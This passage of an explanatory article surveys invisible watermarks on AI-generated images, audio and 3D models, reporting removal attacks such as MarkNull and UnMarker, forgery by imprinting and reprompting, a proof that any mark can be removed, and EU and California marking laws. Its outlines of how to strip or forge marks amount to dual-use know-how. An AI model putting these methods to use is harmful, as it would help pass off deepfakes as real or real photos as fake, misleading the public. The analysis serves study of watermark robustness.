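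An attacker can also add a second mark. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that this suppressed the first mark in all eight methods tested and did much less visible damage than redrawing the picture with a diffusion model.

### From a contest to marks in everyday use

In 2024 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference held "Erasing the Invisible", a contest to remove hidden marks from images. Entrants were told the marking method in only one of the two tracks. One team won both tracks, and its *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) concluded that attackers can remove marks without knowing the method. Even the entry that came fifth of 65, described in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), removed the marks from all 150 test images. Entrants therefore had to compete on image quality as well as removal.

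*MarkNull* (2026) compared removal methods on nine marks, using 100 pictures for each. Its own attack estimates the starting noise with a freely available generator, then changes the picture's internal representation z:

minimise over z: visible change + λ · (θ − 90°)²

where θ is the angle between z and the estimated noise. At 90 degrees the two are uncorrelated, which should leave a detector nothing to match. These are some of the results. For the first two marks, the table gives the share of bits read correctly, where 50% is guessing. For Tree-Ring it gives the share of pictures detected at a 1% false alarm rate.

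| Attack | Stable Signature | PRC | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 79.8% | 95.8% | 91% |
| Autoencoder regeneration | 62.7% | 84.5% | 83% |
| Diffusion regeneration | 48.8% | 96.8% | 78% |
| UnMarker | 93.4% | 91.5% | 46% |
| MarkNull | 49.1% | 51.2% | 43% |

Diffusion regeneration erased Stable Signature but hardly affected PRC, as expected from where the two marks are embedded. The UnMarker row is harder to interpret because most of Stable Signature's bits survived, while the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker worked more than half the time on various models, including those using SynthID and Stable Signature. A different threshold or version of the mark could explain the gap.

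A mark can survive an attack that leaves far fewer than 50% of its bits correct. An older attack left 17% of one video mark's bits correct, so a detector that reversed every bit would read 83% correctly. MarkNull brought the same mark to 50%, and a second video mark to 47%.

In the most important test, on SynthID itself, eight of nine removal methods, including UnMarker, removed the watermark from all 20 pictures. The ninth, autoencoder regeneration, failed on all 20, which fits Gowal and colleagues' account, since they had prepared SynthID specifically for that attack. For a method that succeeded on all 20 pictures, the true success rate is at least 86%, at 95% confidence.

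The researchers had no direct access to the detector, so they asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, whether each picture was marked. Gemini's answers were unreliable. In July 2026 Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) reported that Gemini seemed to repeat its answer about the first file in a chat for every later one, a fault that Google has since fixed. But Gemini kept finding the mark after autoencoder regeneration, so it wasn't missing the mark in every altered picture. The result is good evidence that SynthID can be removed, but a test through the new website would be better.

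Removing a watermark can leave detectable traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a detector on pictures from six removal attacks, and it distinguished them from clean pictures with an AUC of 0.998. It detected both an attack that had removed the mark from only 2 of 186 pictures and one that had succeeded on 334 of 500. But the detector had trained on all six attacks, and deepfake detectors do much worse on methods they haven't seen.

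### Marks on real pictures

Instead of removing a mark, an attacker can forge one. The forger adds a generator's mark to a real photograph so that people dismiss it as AI-made, or adds a company's mark to something offensive so that the company gets the blame. A detector that can detect more heavily damaged marks is harder to evade but may be easier to fool with forged ones.

To forge a mark placed in the starting noise, the forger needs one marked picture and a generator similar to the one that made it. Running the generator backwards on the picture gives an estimate of the marked noise. In reprompting, the forger generates a new picture from that noise. In imprinting, the forger slightly changes a real photograph until running the generator backwards on it gives nearly the same noise. Neither method requires the secret key, because the forger only copies the noise.

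Wang and colleagues tested SemBind, a defence that ties the mark to what the picture shows. It accepted up to 55% of imprinted forgeries and 46% of reprompted ones when the forger had the owner's own generator. Their alternative, Tripwire-WM, leaves the mark in the signs of the noise values and uses their sizes to store a 128-bit summary of the picture's content. It writes each bit by either keeping a size a or replacing it with

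Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

where F(a) is the share of ordinary noise values smaller than a. This swaps large and small values but leaves their overall distribution unchanged, so the noise still looks ordinary. A copied mark brings the old summary with it, and the detector reports a forgery when the summary doesn't fit the picture.

Tripwire-WM accepted no imprinted forgeries and at most 1.8% of reprompted ones, while accepting at least 99% of genuine marked pictures. It roughly doubles the time it takes to generate a picture. It also depends on forgers being unable to query the detector, but they could query one on a public website like Google's. In calibration, 1.4% of unrelated summary-picture pairs matched well enough to pass, so a forger who could check 100 unrelated pictures would have about a 76% chance of finding one that passed.

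Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID to make each mark depend on the picture, so a mark copied onto another picture should fail. They also suggest requiring a marked picture to match a stored fingerprint of one the generator made. Neither measure stops someone from getting a real photograph marked by asking a tool that marks its output to make a trivial edit. The same trick works with signed records.

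### An attack on any mark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that under certain assumptions an attacker can remove any mark, even without knowing how it works. The attacker needs a way to judge whether an output is good enough, and a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality. The attacker makes these changes repeatedly, keeping each one only if the quality hasn't dropped below the original's.

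This is a random walk among good outputs. A mark with few false alarms can appear in only a small share of them, or the detector would often flag unmarked work. Once the walk has gone far enough to forget where it began,

chance that the mark remains ≤ false alarm rate + ε

where ε measures how much the walk still depends on its starting point. The result doesn't have to keep the original meaning. A student who wants to hide the origin of an essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

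The proof assumes that small changes connect most of the good outputs and that the walk spreads among them reasonably quickly. If a request has only one acceptable answer, the walk can't reach another, but the generator also can't vary the answer to hide a mark in it.

Pictures fit these assumptions fairly well. An attacker can redraw one small area at a time with a free image model and use another model, or their own eyes, to judge the result. Zhang and colleagues report removing two image marks, including Stable Signature, and three text marks, with only minor loss of quality. A forger who needs a particular face in a particular room has fewer acceptable pictures to choose from, but can still vary the skin texture and shadows in many ways.

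Video is harder to attack because each frame has to continue naturally into the next, so the attacker would have to change several frames together and the attack could take much longer. For speech, one program could regenerate a syllable at a time while a transcription program and a speaker verifier check that the words and voice stay the same. Zhang and colleagues expected the argument to extend to sound as models improved, but their experiments covered only text and images. The theorem doesn't give a practical running time for any of these media.

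### Everyday handling

Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. They want the mark to survive the changes people ordinarily make to pictures, and attacks by outsiders to cost too much to run on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues agree that weaker marks have uses, such as keeping generated pictures out of training data.

There is strong evidence that hidden marks can survive editing. Gowal and colleagues put 10,000 photographs through 30 kinds of edit, including crops, filters and added text. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the partner version of SynthID detected 99.98% of the marks, compared with 90.6% for the next best method. With every edit at its harshest, it still detected 99.7%. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark exposed a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026,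 after people had taken screenshots of it and shared it on several platforms.

The computing time needed to remove a hidden mark now looks like a weaker deterrent. UnMarker takes over 700 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics card, but the fast version of MarkNull takes half a second, and it also removed SynthID from all 20 pictures. At that speed, one card could process 7,200 pictures an hour. SynthID is therefore useful for detecting fakes shared by people who don't try to remove it, probably the majority, but an organised campaign could remove it from its pictures with little computing time.

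The checking tools have also made mistakes without any attack. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Gemini about one image connected with a White House post and got contradictory answers. In October Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. A mark can show that a tool produced a file, but not which parts the tool invented. When Novak made a fake picture of Donald Trump with the politician Ken Paxton and a McDonald's mascot, Gemini identified only the mascot as fake.

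### Sound and 3D models

SynthID also marks sound. A simple audio mark adds a faint pattern of pluses and minuses, known only to the owner, to the samples of a recording. The detector multiplies the recording by the same pattern and averages the result. The speech mostly cancels out and the mark adds up, so its strength in standard deviations is

z = (α/σ) · √n

where α is the size of the mark, σ is the typical size of the speech and n is the number of samples. If the mark is 100 times weaker than the speech, ten seconds at 16,000 samples per second give z = 0.01 × √160,000 = 4. Unmarked sound would score that high by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

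Compression and telephone lines reduce n. If the mark and the speech are spread evenly up to 8,000 hertz, a line that keeps only 300 to 3,400 hertz leaves 39% of the useful signal. The strength z falls from 4 to 2.5, and the detector would need 26 seconds of speech to restore it. MP3 compression can do more damage because it discards inaudible sounds, which are where a designer would like to hide a mark.

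Playing the sound through a loudspeaker and recording it again adds echoes and noise and disturbs the timing. If the clocks of the two devices differ by 50 parts per million, the recording drifts by eight samples in ten seconds, and the pattern no longer lines up. The detector can try other speeds and starting points, but trying 1,000 of them would raise the chance of a false alarm from 1 in 30,000 to about 3%. Designers can reduce these problems with slower patterns and trained decoders, though these usually require a louder mark or fewer bits.

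One way to mark a 3D model is to shift points on its surface. Suppose each shift is 0.02 mm and a 3D printer makes random errors of 0.1 mm. The errors hide the mark at any single point, but averaging over 10,000 points reduces them to 0.001 mm. The owner could recover the mark from a scan if the scan lines up with the original model to within a small fraction of 0.02 mm. The mark may be lost entirely if someone rebuilds the surface from new points or shares only pictures of the model.

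### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The Act separately requires clear labels on deepfakes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Act's transparency duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but kept the marking duty, which was in force by December 2026.

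The code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. It is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers publicly accessible generators of images, video and audio with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one and offer a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Each violation carries a penalty of $5,000, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*.

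The removal results make the words about feasibility important. If courts read "extraordinarily difficult to remove" to mean that a mark must withstand a determined attacker, no mark in the *MarkNull* tests would clearly qualify. A standard based on ordinary edits would be achievable, and SynthID would probably meet it. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) also requires only that each provider's tool recognise that provider's own output, so someone with an unknown picture may have to try several tools unless more companies adopt a shared mark.

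### Generators anyone can download

A company that runs its generator on its own servers can mark everything before the user receives it. If people can download the model, they can delete the marking step, start from their own unmarked noise or replace the part of the model that adds the mark. Gowal and colleagues consider removal especially easy when the marking system is also public.

The laws cover some of these cases. The EU Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50. In California, a provider that learns a licensee has disabled the disclosures must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From January 2027 the state's rules will also apply to hosting platforms, which National Law Review describes as sites or apps that offer a generator's source code or model weights for download. This could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it won't affect copies already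 on people's computers, and revoking a licence is unlikely to stop a forger.

Forgers can also use downloadable generators to attack the marks on pictures made by other generators. *MarkNull* attacked SynthID using Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older free model that can't match the quality of Google's generator. A forger can therefore make a picture with the best commercial tool and remove its mark at home with a much weaker one.
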